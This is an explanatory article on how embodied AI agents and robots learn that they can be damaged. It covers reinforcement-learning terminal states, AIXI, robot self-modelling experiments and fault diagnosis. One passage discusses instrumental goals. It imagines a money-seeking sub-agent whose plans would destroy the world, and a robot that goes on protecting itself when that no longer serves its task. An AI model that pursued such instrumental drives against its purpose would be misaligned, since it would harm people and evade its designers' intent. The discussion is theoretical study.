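# How embodied AI agents learn that they can be damaged, and whether it changes their goals

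## Agents, bodies and the ways a body can fail

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts through physical parts, such as cameras, motors and a computer. Those parts belong to the world the agent perceives and acts on, and that world can break them. Robots and animals are clear examples. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (Chen and Chen, 2026) also counts a simulated body, as long as its current state changes what the agent can perceive and do, and the agent's actions have consequences for that same body.

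Much of the theory of artificial agents leaves out physical damage. It comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that use rewards to learn which actions to take, and it usually treats an agent's sensors and motors as fixed channels to the outside world. An agent that can be damaged must also learn which events would blind it, cripple it or stop it from computing. It has to learn this using the same sensors and computer that are at risk.

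### The agent loop

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent and its environment as a loop. The environment has a state that the agent cannot see directly. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of that state, often partial or noisy, and uses it to update an internal state, which summarises what the agent has observed and done so far. A rule called the policy turns the internal state into an action. The action changes the environment's state, and the loop repeats. The agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) combines the observation and reward from each time step into a single *percept*. Its policy maps the whole history of actions and percepts to the next action.

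Different hidden states can produce the same observation, a problem known as perceptual aliasing. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many different places, each of which may require a different action. Damage causes the same problem, since a black image could mean either a dark room or a dead camera.

A good policy is one with a high *value*, meaning that the agent can expect to collect a lot of reward by following it. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from the present moment is

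r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

and the value is the average of this sum over everything that might happen under the policy. If γ is 0.99, a single reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth about 0.86 now, and after 17 steps about 0.84. Murphy also gives the discount a second reading, as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at each step. An agent that takes ten steps a second with γ = 0.95 then acts as though it had about two seconds left. On this reading the chance of ending is the same everywhere. It does not rise in a dangerous place, so a constant discount factor cannot by itself represent a danger that the agent could avoid.

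### World models and self-models

Suppose a robot sorts parts from a conveyor belt in a workshop. It has a camera, an arm and an on-board computer that runs its policy, and it receives a reward of 1 for each part it puts in the right bin. Its percepts are camera images, readings from the arm's joints, and the reward. A crane overhead carries crates and sometimes drops one.

The robot can plan if it has a *world model*, a learned model that predicts what the robot will perceive if it acts in a given way. It can then compare several ways of reaching for a part before it moves. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that an embodied agent's world model must, besides predicting the next image, represent the agent as part of the world and track whether its sensors and motors still work and how reliable its current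 policy and predictions are.

A *self-model* is the part of a model that represents the agent itself. Some self-models might contain only the body's shape and motion, such as the length of each arm segment and where the gripper goes when the shoulder joint turns ten degrees. A model of the body's working condition instead represents things like whether the left half of the camera image is still usable, or how much force the elbow motor can deliver today. A robot could have an excellent geometric model of its arm but no representation of a motor that is wearing out.

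Neither of those models includes the agent's own reasoning. To include it, the robot would need to represent that its choices come from a computer inside its chassis, that the computer takes time to produce them, and that a crate could crush the computer. This is the hardest part of a self-model to test against experience, because the robot runs every test on that same computer.

### Losing perception, action or computation

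When a crate cracks the camera, the robot loses perception. The loop keeps running and the arm still responds to commands, but the percepts carry less information about the hidden state. The robot can't tell from a single dark or blurred frame whether the camera or the lighting has failed. Christov-Moore and colleagues list simple ways to simulate this kind of loss, such as masking parts of the observation, adding noise, or lowering a sensor's precision as a running count of damage rises.

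A robot can lose the ability to act while its camera images stay sharp. If the crate bends the elbow, the policy still selects "lift", but the camera shows the arm hanging still. The mismatch between the command and its result is the evidence of damage. A robot that is resting its arm may therefore receive the same percepts as it would with a healthy elbow, and discover the fault only when it next tries to move. A simulation can reproduce loss of action by gradually weakening a motor or randomly disabling some of the available actions.

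Computation can also fail gradually. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest capping the computation available at each step according to temperature or energy, disturbing the policy's parameters, and wiping parts of the agent's memory. If the workshop robot's computer ran at half speed, each part on the belt would travel twice as far between decisions, and the robot might conclude that the belt had sped up. Memory damage is worse because it can erase the record the robot would need to detect the change.

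An agent that loses all computation has no percepts left to interpret. Martin and colleagues formalise such a death in two ways. In the first, the environment stops producing percepts, and the interaction halts because a policy can choose an action only after a history that ends in a percept. In the second, the agent enters a state it can never leave, where it receives the same percept forever whatever it does. They prove that an agent which only maximises value behaves identically under both descriptions, as long as the percept in the death state carries a reward of zero. Such an agent can therefore take death into account without representing it explicitly. However, its model must already contain its expectations about death, because it cannot learn afterwards.

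### Terminal states and the episode reset

Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a vocabulary for these conditions in the language of reinforcement learning.

| Term | Definition, following Christov-Moore and colleagues | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The capacity of states of the world to change an agent's sensors, policy or motors directly | Dust settles on the lens; a crate bends the elbow |
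| Terminal state | A state from which no other state is reachable, whatever action the agent takes | The on-board computer lies crushed |
| Integrity | The agent's ability to avoid terminal states, given the present condition of its parts | Gone once a crate is falling and the robot can no longer get clear |
| Vulnerability | The extent to which changes in sensors, policy or motors make a terminal state more likely | A robot with a cracked camera fails to see the next crate |
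| Mortality | The condition of an agent that has to contend with terminal states | The robot works under the crane with no reset |

Sensitivity is not in itself a defect, since fitting a new gripper changes a robot's motors and learning changes its policy. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that even an ordinary simulated agent is slightly sensitive, because rewards alter its parameters, although the simulated world usually does not change its senses or its basic set of actions. They regard the link between sensitivity and vulnerability as a trade-off, because an agent that can be greatly improved can also be badly damaged.

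Their definition of vulnerability is fairly narrow because it counts damage only to the extent that it brings a terminal state closer. It excludes, for example, a scratched lens that halves the robot's output without ever endangering the robot. For studying what an agent can learn about damage, it is more useful to define vulnerability as the degree to which events in the environment can impair the agent's sensing, acting or computing, whether or not they bring a terminal state closer.

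Irreversibility comes in degrees, and terminal states are the extreme case. Putting a shattered glass jar back together takes far more time and energy than putting its lid back on. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure irreversibility by how much of both it takes to undo a change, and they treat a terminal state as infinitely irreversible from the agent's own standpoint, even if somebody outside could restore its parts. They also describe a terminal state as one with no possible continuation within the agent's own world model. This definition is somewhat loose, because a robot that had learned about a technician who replaces crushed computers and restores their memory might reasonably predict that having its own computer crushed would only interrupt it.

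"Terminal state" has a much milder meaning in ordinary reinforcement learning. Many tasks come in episodes. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples, and the terminal state of a maze trip may simply be the exit. Murphy defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself with zero reward, after which a new episode may begin from a new starting state. The agent's internal state usually resets too, but the learning algorithm can keep the policy's parameters from one episode to the next. A simulated workshop robot can therefore lose its computer in a thousand episodes and still learn a policy that avoids the crane, whereas a single physical robot without backups has no second episode in which to use the lesson.

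Chen and Chen's experiment compares lasting damage with erased damage in a simulated agent. The agent's health starts at 350 and can only fall. In each encounter it may answer or refuse a request, and it may ask its partner for protection against wear. The researchers made branching copies of 200 agents with established histories, then repeated the procedure with a second set of 200. In some branches damage accumulated until death, while in others the simulation restored the agent's health after every round. Forcing the agent to use wording that suited its partner, rather than wording that didn't, raised the probability of protection by about 0.30 in both conditions and immediately lengthened its expected remaining life by about 0.30 rounds. At the start of the next round, the gain in remaining life persisted where damage lasted but was exactly zero where health had been restored.

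The zero follows from the design, because restoring everyone's health removes any difference in health. Chen and Chen also found that the agent's choices depended slightly more on its bodily condition when damage lasted, by 0.016 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. That comparison is confounded because the mortal agents maximised expected remaining life, while those with restored health maximised a separate score for partner cooperation. The experiment therefore shows what a reset removes, but does not isolate how lasting damage alone would change an agent with a fixed goal.

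### AIXI, an ideal agent outside the world

Some of the sharpest arguments about damage concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed. AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it considers every computable one. It represents each environment as a computer program that turns actions into percepts, and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs weigh more. Each new percept eliminates the programs that would have produced something else. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward up to its planning horizon, averaged over the remaining programs by weight.

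Suppose, as a toy case, that there are only two candidate programs for the workshop. One, 20 bits long, always outputs a clear view of the belt. The other, 23 bits long, outputs the clear view for 99 steps and a black image from the 100th step on. The first program begins with 2³, or eight, times the weight of the second. After 99 clear images the ratio is unchanged, because both programs predicted every image. Only the 100th image can separate them. An uneventful record, however long, cannot change the relative weight of two hypotheses that both predict it but differ about what comes next.

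No computer can run AIXI exactly, because AIXI is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that the environments AIXI considers are all computable, so the agent stands outside every world it reasons about, like a person playing a video game with a controller. An *embedded agent*, such as any real robot, is smaller than the world it reasons about, is made of the same materials, and does its reasoning with a physical part of that world. Researchers dispute whether AIXI could still learn that an event in the world will stop it, and some critics have argued that it would destroy itself.

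### Final and instrumental goals

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. The workshop robot's final goal, as defined by its reward, is to sort parts, and keeping the lens clean is an instrumental goal. Sutton and Barto similarly advise designers to specify what the agent should achieve and leave open how to achieve it.

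Knowledge of danger can change a robot's behaviour without changing its final goal. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.99. If nothing can interrupt its work, the value of staying where it is equals 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If there is a 1% chance after each step that a crate permanently crushes the computer, the value falls to 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Learning about the crane therefore halves the value the robot assigns to that spot, but the reward function stays the same. A robot that moves away for this reason does so to sort more parts.

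In practice, means and ends can be harder to keep separate. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that wants to save the world and spends much of its time on the subgoal of making money. If it sets up a sub-agent that pursues only money, the sub-agent may propose plans that make more money by destroying the world, because it treats as an end what the whole agent wanted only as a means. A robot with a component devoted to avoiding damage could have a similar problem, which would show if the robot kept protecting itself when doing so no longer helped it sort anything.

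Christov-Moore and colleagues, by contrast, take persistence to be the fundamental drive of an embodied agent, and they argue that mortality can lead such an agent to care for others. Both their view and the reward-based account can predict that a robot will move out from under the crane, so seeing it do so does not show which is right.

What can an agent learn from its percepts about its own vulnerability, including its vulnerability to events that would end those percepts? And does learning this change the agent's final goals, or only how it pursues them?

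## Robots that learn a model of their own bodies

Most robots get a model of their own body from engineers, who measure the parts, write equations for the joints and build a simulator in which software can try out movements. This model describes the robot as built, so it becomes wrong when a part bends or falls off. For about two decades, some roboticists have worked on robots that infer the model from their own movements and revise it when their bodies change. These experiments show fairly directly what a machine can learn about damage to itself from what it senses.

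### Guessing a body from how it tilts

In 2006 researchers at Cornell University, including Hod Lipson, demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor on each joint to confirm it had reached the commanded angle, and two sensors that measured the tilt of the main body. The tilt readings were the robot's only evidence about its shape.

The robot made a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way, and produced 15 candidates. Some had limbs joined in a chain, and others had limbs joined in a branching tree. Very different bodies can tilt the same way after one movement, so the software looked for a new movement for which the candidates' predicted tilts differed most. The robot performed it, and the software searched again with the added measurement.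 After 16 movements, the software kept the most accurate candidate.

Suppose two candidate models both predict a tilt of 5° when the robot raises a front leg, but predict 5° and 20° when it pushes down with a back leg. Raising the front leg can't distinguish them, while pushing with the back leg will provide evidence against at least one of them. The robot therefore picks the movement for which the candidates' predicted readings are most spread out. The observer in the earlier workshop example could only wait for an image that separated the two programs, but a robot may be able to produce the distinguishing observation itself by moving.

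The Cornell team compared this method with two versions that used random movements, running each version 30 times with the same number of movements and roughly 250,000 simulations per run. The robot found the correct arrangement of its limbs in 13 runs when it chose movements by disagreement. Alternating random movements with modelling made almost no difference, as the robot succeeded in 8 runs that way and in 7 when it made all its random movements before modelling began.

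Even the best method failed more often than it succeeded, and a robot without a blueprint cannot directly tell which runs failed. But it can measure how much its surviving candidate models disagree. Across the 30 runs, this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the model's true error, so it is a usable but rough guide. The team selected the model from the run whose candidates agreed most.

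The software then searched for a sequence of movements that drove the simulated body forward, and the real robot performed it. The robot moved forward fairly consistently with 30 gaits planned this way, though not exactly as far as the model predicted. Thirty random sequences produced no forward trend.

Next, the researchers removed the lower part of one leg. An unexpected pattern of movements and sensor readings, or a signal from outside, could restart the modelling, this time from the model of the intact body. The remaining part of the leg was 9.7 cm long, and after 16 more movements the robot's estimate of that length was off by 2.2 cm on average. With random movements, the average errors were 5.6 and 4.6 cm. The robot then used the revised model to plan a new gait and moved forward again.

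This recovery depended on the software keeping the old arrangement of limbs after the damage and adjusting only their sizes. That suited a shortened leg, but the software could not represent a seized joint.

### Neural models of the whole arm

Columbia Engineering's *Robots Learn How to Move By Watching Themselves* compares those early self-models to stick figures. Lipson later moved to Columbia University, where his laboratory replaced the explicit simulations with neural networks.

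Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson trained a neural network as a self-model for a robotic arm with four joints, as Evarts (2019) reports in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines*. The arm moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. After less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the physical arm to within about 4 cm. In a task that involved picking up objects and dropping them into a container, the arm succeeded every time when it could recalibrate its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the self-model without feedback. To simulate damage, the researchers replaced one part of the arm with a deformed, 3D-printed one that extended the gripper and changed its angle. The robot detected the change, recorded new random movements, retrained the network and resumed the task with little loss of performance.

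In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network to represent a robot's whole body, because a model that predicts only the gripper's position cannot be used to tell whether the elbow will hit a shelf. Given a set of joint angles and a point in space, the network outputs the point's distance from the surface of the body. To check a planned movement for collisions, the software queries the network for points on the obstacle and checks whether the body would touch any of them.

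Chen and colleagues surrounded a four-joint arm with five depth cameras and recorded 7,888 poses. The resulting model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In a simulated test with 100 targets and an obstacle, the planner found 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid collisions, and 92 of them did.

One method for detecting damage compares two errors in the model's predictions. The software measures how far the predicted body differs from what the cameras show now, and how far it differed from what they showed earlier at the same joint angles. If the error is now much larger, the body has changed. To find out how, the software searches for the joint angles at which the model's prediction best matches the shape in view. If one joint's inferred angle keeps differing from the commanded angle, for example by staying fixed, its motor has failed. If every inferred angle matches its command,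 the motors work and the body's shape must have changed.

The researchers tried both cases on the physical arm. They unplugged a motor's data cable, which left the joint stuck at 90°, and the software inferred an angle of about 90° whatever the command. They also attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, and the software correctly detected a change of shape. Updating the self-model took 50 new examples and about eight minutes of training, compared with about a day for the original training. The software could choose between only two diagnoses, and the researchers left for later work cases where both faults occur together.

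Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, managed with one ordinary camera. For each point in space and set of joint angles, their network predicts how densely the body fills the point and whether the camera can see it there. Multiplying those two values, and adding up the products along a line of sight, gives one pixel of a predicted silhouette:

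pixel = Σ (density × visibility)

Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted silhouettes and the real ones. The network therefore learns a three-dimensional model of the body without three-dimensional measurements. It used 10,000 images for training and validation. On 2,000 unseen images, its predictions matched the real silhouettes more closely than the training images with the most similar joint angles did.

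For the damage test, Hu and colleagues replaced a straight link in the arm with a bent one. The predicted silhouette no longer covered the arm in the camera image, which revealed the change. They then retrained the network on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 images of the bent arm, and its predictions matched the images more closely.

Poor camera images make the mismatch less reliable. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) repeated the experiments with blur, random black and white pixels, and electronic noise added to the images, and the self-models became much worse. The original method also separated the arm from its background by colour, which failed when the background was cluttered. Filtering the images and training another network to pick out the robot restored most of the accuracy. Without such corrections, a robot could mistake a dirty lens for a deformed arm, since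 either would increase the difference between the predicted and actual images.

The camera in these arm experiments was also outside the robot. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a 12-joint legged robot that learned how its body moves from a single first-person camera. In the survey's account, a robot has to keep inferring its body model, and this one can continuously compare its predictions with incoming images, detect a damaged component and change its behaviour.

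### Soft wrists and humanoids

A soft robot's body is harder to model because it moves by deforming and its parts wear out quickly. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a wrist from six plastic lattice cylinders that lengthen or shorten when a motor twists them. A camera inside the wrist measures how far its end plate has moved, and a network estimates the forces and torques on the wrist from this displacement. Cutting a strut of the lattice changes the relationship between displacement and force, so a self-model learned before the cut gives the wrong forces.

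The researchers prepared for damage by causing it. They trained the network on cylinders that they had cut or burned in known places, and then chose 30 representative damage states. When the wrist suffers new damage, the software calculates the forces that each of those states would produce and finds the weighted mixture that best fits recent measurements:

force = a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + a₃₀F₃₀

Only the weights change, so the network needs no retraining. For a single cylinder, the process took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and reduced the average sensing error by 87%. In another test, a larger robot arm used the wrist to feel its way along a curved surface. Before it was damaged, the wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one cylinder and cut another, it could not finish the path with its old model, but with the adapted model it again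 averaged 85% contact over three trials. Adaptation requires a reference, such as a force sensor or a known weight, because the damaged wrist cannot supply the correct forces itself.

Speed matters in self-diagnosis because a partly broken machine is likely to deteriorate further while it gathers data about its condition, as Avtges and colleagues point out. A robot that has to move to diagnose itself may therefore add to the damage.

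When other robots are in view, a robot learning a model of its own body has to know which body is its own. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using a humanoid with 29 joints and an external camera that shows two bodies. The software receives the joint angles but no label identifying which body they belong to. It learns from the fact that the joint angles should fit one body in an image taken at the same moment, but will rarely fit any body in an image from another moment. It picked the right body in 99.69% of images that included a person and 99.50% of simulated images that included an identical robot. Two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 43% and 63% given the same scenes and joint angles, where guessing would give 50%.

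Chen, Gao and colleagues then used the selected silhouettes to train a model of the space the humanoid occupies. Using this model, the robot brought its hand within 10 cm of a target in 44 of 50 trials. When the researchers deliberately replaced half of the robot's silhouettes with those of the other body, the overlap between predicted and true silhouettes fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. A robot that confused itself with its neighbour could presumably record the neighbour's broken arm as its own. The researchers tested reaching, planning and imitation but not damage, so it remains unclear how badly a limb could be bent before the robot stopped recognising itself.

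### Recovering without a diagnosis

A robot can also recover from damage without working out what broke. Cully, Clune and colleagues argue in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) that diagnosis requires expensive sensors and often fails, because the diagnosis is wrong or engineers have prepared no response to that fault. Their six-legged robot instead searches for a way of walking that still works.

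Most of the search takes place before any damage. An algorithm tests millions of gaits in a simulation of the intact robot and stores about 13,000 good ones in a map, arranged by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. Each entry has a predicted speed, which the robot treats as uncertain. When the real robot's performance drops, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed. It then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser degree, for similar gaits. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg performs badly, the predicted speeds of other gaits that rely on that leg also fall. The robot repeats this process until it measures a speed above 90% of the highest speed still predicted in the map.

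Cully and colleagues compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. The speeds after adaptation are medians over 40 runs.

| Condition of the robot | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait after adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
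| Makeshift repair to a leg tip | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds. The stored map was essential, since a similar search over the gait's 36 original parameters found nothing that worked.

After the robot lost a leg, most of the gaits in the map that still had high predicted speeds barely used that leg. An engineer could infer the damage from the map, but the robot has no separate estimate of which leg is missing. What it has learned also applies only to walking speed, whereas the 2006 robot's corrected leg length could in principle serve any task that involves the leg. Avtges and colleagues draw the same distinction, and note that methods that adjust only a robot's control cannot restore its sense of its own forces. They also accept that self-modelling generally needs more data, though it can cope with very large changes to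 the body.

Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, tests recovery from damage without the advantage of a prepared map. In his benchmark, several search methods start with the same damaged soft robot and its ordinary gait. Each method has nine trials, with the robot reset before each one. The methods adjust the timing of the robot's actuators, while its damaged structure stays the same. If no trial improves on the ordinary gait, the robot can keep using it. A real robot has no such reset, so a fall in the third trial might cause new damage that carries over into the fourth.

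### What the self-models leave out

These self-models detect changes to the body, whether or not the changes are damage. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' software gives the same diagnosis for an unplugged cable and an overheated motor, because in both cases the motor doesn't respond to commands. It would report both a bent link and a newly attached tool as changes of shape. Avtges and colleagues don't distinguish damage from repair, and they don't need to for their purpose. Glued cylinders differed from their original stiffness by about 9%, some stiffer and some softer, so the wrist had to adapt to repairs too.

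The models also leave out the outside event behind a change. According to Columbia Engineering, Yuhang Hu imagines a household robot that notices its arm is bent after bumping into furniture, adjusts its movements and keeps working. His self-model could represent the bend but not the furniture, so it would give the robot no reason to avoid the furniture next time. The workshop robot could likewise update its model after every falling crate without ever connecting crates with bent elbows. To make that connection, it would need a world model that covers both, and a way to tell a fault in its body from a change in its surroundings. During data collection, Hu and colleagues' software uses a fixed rule instead. If a joint has not reached its target within one second, the software assumes that the arm has hit something, and it would assume the same if a motor had died.

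The models also describe only the body's present shape or response. They do not estimate how close the body is to breaking, such as how much more load a joint can bear, and they receive no pain signal as strain builds up. In Columbia Engineering's *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), Lipson called the self-awareness that the whole-body model demonstrates "trivial compared to that of humans".

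The self-models also leave out the robot's computer. Hu and colleagues' self-model occupies 333 kilobytes of memory, and their robot arm has a small onboard computer. The network returns an answer for any point and any joint angles, but no query corresponds to the computer being crushed. A model of occupied space might show the computer's casing as part of the body, but not that the robot's predictions depend on what is inside it. The damage tests left the computers intact, and recovery relied on them. Evarts reported that Kwiatkowski and Lipson were exploring in 2019 whether robots could model their own minds as well as their bodies, but a robot that could predict its own decisions might still not represent the hardware that makes them.

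## Telling a broken sensor or motor from a changed world

A robot has to take four steps to connect damage to its body with an outside cause: notice that a prediction failed, decide whether its body or its surroundings changed, attribute the change to an event, and generalise from that event to others it has not yet experienced. An early mistake leads to mistakes in the later steps. If the workshop robot mistakes a dead camera for a power cut, it will never learn that the crate that hit the camera is dangerous.

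### Noticing that a prediction failed

A world model's predictions are always slightly wrong, so the robot needs a threshold for errors worth investigating. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, tested a single-camera agent that rejects any image its world model reconstructs unusually badly. They set the threshold at five standard deviations from the average error in normal operation.

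If a robot received ten images a second and its errors followed a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations would produce about 1,200 false alarms a day, while a threshold of five would produce about one every four days. But errors from slow damage, such as dust settling on a lens, can stay below a high threshold for a long time.

The size of the error can also mislead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, studied robots that plan with a fixed world model while a miscalibrated axis or a slipped joint distorts their commands. They point out that a weakened motor can reduce the model's total error, because the robot moves less and the model makes smaller errors on small movements. A monitor that tracked only total error could therefore rate the faulty robot as healthier than the intact one.

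### A dead camera or a dark room

Suppose the workshop robot's camera image suddenly turns black. Either the lights have gone out or the camera has died. In this workshop the lights fail four times as often as the camera, so the prior odds of a broken camera to a dark room are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | broken camera) / P(evidence | dark room)

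A black image is almost certain in both cases, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds remain 1 to 4. The probability that the camera is broken stays at 0.2, however closely the robot examines the image.

Now suppose the robot also has a light sensor on its chassis. The sensor reads "bright" with a probability of 0.95 in a lit room and 0.05 in a dark one. If the camera is broken, the room is still lit, so a reading of "bright" changes the odds to

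1/4 × 0.95/0.05 = 19/4

and the probability of a broken camera rises to 19/23, or about 0.83. A reading of "dark" would have changed the odds to 1/76, and the probability would have fallen to about 0.013.

This calculation assumes that exactly one of the two things has happened and that the camera and the light sensor fail independently. A falling crate could easily break both. Suppose half of the accidents that break the camera also cut the light sensor's cable, and that a disconnected sensor always reads "dark". The probability that the sensor reads "dark" when the camera is broken then rises from 0.05 to 0.525. After a "dark" reading, the probability that the camera is broken is about 0.12, roughly nine times the earlier figure. A second sensor is therefore most useful if it fails for different reasons from the first.

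The robot can also produce evidence by acting. It might switch on a lamp beside the camera, which lights up the image in a dark room unless the lamp fails, say one time in ten. If the image lights up, the camera works. If the image stays black, the odds of a broken camera increase tenfold, because a broken camera always produces a black image and a working one does so only a tenth of the time. From the original odds of 1 to 4, the probability of a broken camera rises to about 0.71. Including the earlier reading of "bright" raises it to about 0.98. Like the movements that the Cornell robot chose, the lamp test works because the competing explanations predict different results.

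### Checking whether commands still work

A motor fault is easier to test for because every movement provides some evidence. Li and colleagues' method uses the robot's world model to predict what the robot would have observed if its commands had been distorted in various ways, such as by rotating every movement ten degrees. The method then takes the distortion whose predictions best match the real observations as its estimate.

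The method counts only the part of an error that such a distortion could have caused. Suppose an offset in an arm's base joint can only move the hand sideways, and the hand ends up 3 mm to the side of its predicted position and 4 mm above it. Only the 3 mm sideways error counts as evidence of an offset. The 4 mm vertical error must have another source, such as a flaw in the model.

Once the evidence is strong enough, the planner reverses the estimated distortion in each new command. In a simulated block-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 65.0% to 86.2%. In a harder task with a cube, the rate rose only from 37.8% to 43.2%. In both tasks the robot did about as well as one given the true distortion at the same moment, so a more accurate estimate would have added little. Li and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm whose base joint had an offset that none of its joint sensors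 detected. The average error in reaching a target fell from 36 mm to between 3 and 5 mm.

The method needs data from a healthy robot for comparison. Li and colleagues prove that if a distortion is smaller than the model's normal variation between recording sessions, no amount of data from one session will let the robot detect it. Healthy data from the same session removes that limit. The method also covers only distortions it can reverse. A dead motor in effect multiplies every command by zero, and no adjustment to the command can undo that.

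Even a perfect estimate of how far the robot's movements fall short may not identify the cause. A weak motor and an oily floor can both make the robot travel half as far as it intended. The robot could find out which is responsible by driving onto another floor, where it would still fall short if the motor were weak. Similarly, if the camera image stays black when the robot moves to a room that is almost certainly lit, the camera is probably broken.

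### Attributing the damage to an event

To find out what broke its camera, the robot can compare how often the camera fails during different events. Suppose its record contains four crate impacts, three of which broke the camera, and 200 quiet periods, during which the camera failed once. A uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. With that prior, the estimated failure rate is

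(failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

which gives 4/6, or about 0.67, for impacts and 2/202, or about 0.01, for quiet periods. The robot should therefore expect a camera failure to be about 67 times as likely during an impact as during a quiet period.

The estimate for impacts is still rough, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. A robot whose camera broke in its only impact would also estimate the rate at 0.67, but with a standard deviation of about 0.24. More impacts would make the estimate more precise, but each would probably break another camera.

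A robot's camera can fail more often after impacts even if the impacts don't cause the failures. Suppose the robot works near a crane, and power surges both make the crane drop its crates and burn out the camera. The robot could collect the same data as if the crates had broken the camera, but moving away from the crane would not protect it. Statisticians call this confounding, and the surge is a common cause. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to a measure of an agent's control over what it senses, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain that observed data can replace an experiment only if the agent can rule out common causes and the possibility that the supposed effect influences the supposed cause. Otherwise, the agent has to set one variable itself and see how the other responds.

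The workshop robot cannot drop crates, but it could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to work under the crane or beside it. Over many days, surges would be about equally common in both places, so a large difference in camera failures would have to come from the location. However, the experiment would expose the robot to the danger it is trying to measure.

The record of three failures in four impacts also requires somebody to repair the camera between trials, because a broken camera cannot fail again. Without repairs, the robot would learn nothing more about cameras from impacts after the first failure. The robot must count only new failures, not every period in which the image is black. If a crate broke the camera and it stayed broken for 50 of the 200 quiet periods, counting black periods would give quiet periods an estimated failure rate of 51/202, or about 0.25, and make them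 look dangerous.

Repairs can also distort the record. If a technician glues a cracked camera housing back together, the camera will be weaker at the next impact than it was at the last one.

### Predicting the effects of new events

Suppose the robot sees a toolbox on a high shelf for the first time. If it keeps a separate count for each kind of event, it can't use its four crate impacts to judge the risk from toolboxes. With a uniform prior and no trials of either, it would estimate a 1/2 chance that a falling toolbox breaks the camera, and the same chance for a falling sheet of paper.

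A model that represents why falling crates do damage can make better predictions. A 10 kg crate that falls three metres lands with about 294 joules of energy, as does a 15 kg toolbox that falls two metres. If the robot has learned that the failure rate depends on impact energy, it can predict that the toolbox will break the camera about two times in three. A falling sheet of paper carries almost no energy, so it poses almost no danger.

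The model predicts damage from impact energy, so it would rate a spark from a welder as harmless. The spark has almost no impact energy but could still ruin a camera. The record of crates would not correct this mistake, because energy predicts their effects well. The robot would have to encounter sparks or learn about them from someone else.

### Sensor and motor status as hidden variables

A world model can combine several of these inferences if its hidden state includes the condition of the robot's body. In the workshop, the hidden state might record whether the lights are on, whether the camera works and how much force the elbow can deliver. The model could then learn that the lights usually come back on, that a broken camera stays broken until somebody repairs it, and that impacts make camera failure more likely.

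Such a model can use how long a signal lasts as evidence. Suppose a dark room has a 0.1 probability of becoming light again each minute, while a dead camera never recovers. The probability that a dark room stays dark for 20 minutes is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. If the odds that the camera is broken start at 1 to 4, 20 minutes of black images raise them to about 2 to 1. A long run of black images can thus distinguish the two explanations where a single image could not, provided that the model has learned how long darkness usually lasts.

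Most learned world models have no explicit variable for whether the camera works. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version of Dreamer, a widely used family of agents that learn a world model and then practise inside it. A neural network compresses past observations and actions into a memory. It predicts a compact description of the current observation from this memory, then forms a second description using both the memory and the real observation. Training adjusts the network to make the two descriptions agree, reconstruct images and predict rewards. Information about a damaged camera can enter the memory if it helps with those predictions, but the training does not guarantee this.

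The memory may also leave out a condition that the robot's sensors never register. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calls such conditions "unknown unknowns" and demonstrates the problem on physical robots in tasks inspired by cooking. For example, a model trained only on colour images may have no representation of heat, and so cannot represent uncertainty about whether something is overheating. The paper proposes giving the model data from additional kinds of sensors during training. The temperature may still be uncertain afterwards, but the model can then represent that uncertainty. The workshop robot's model could similarly lack a representation of a motor's temperature.

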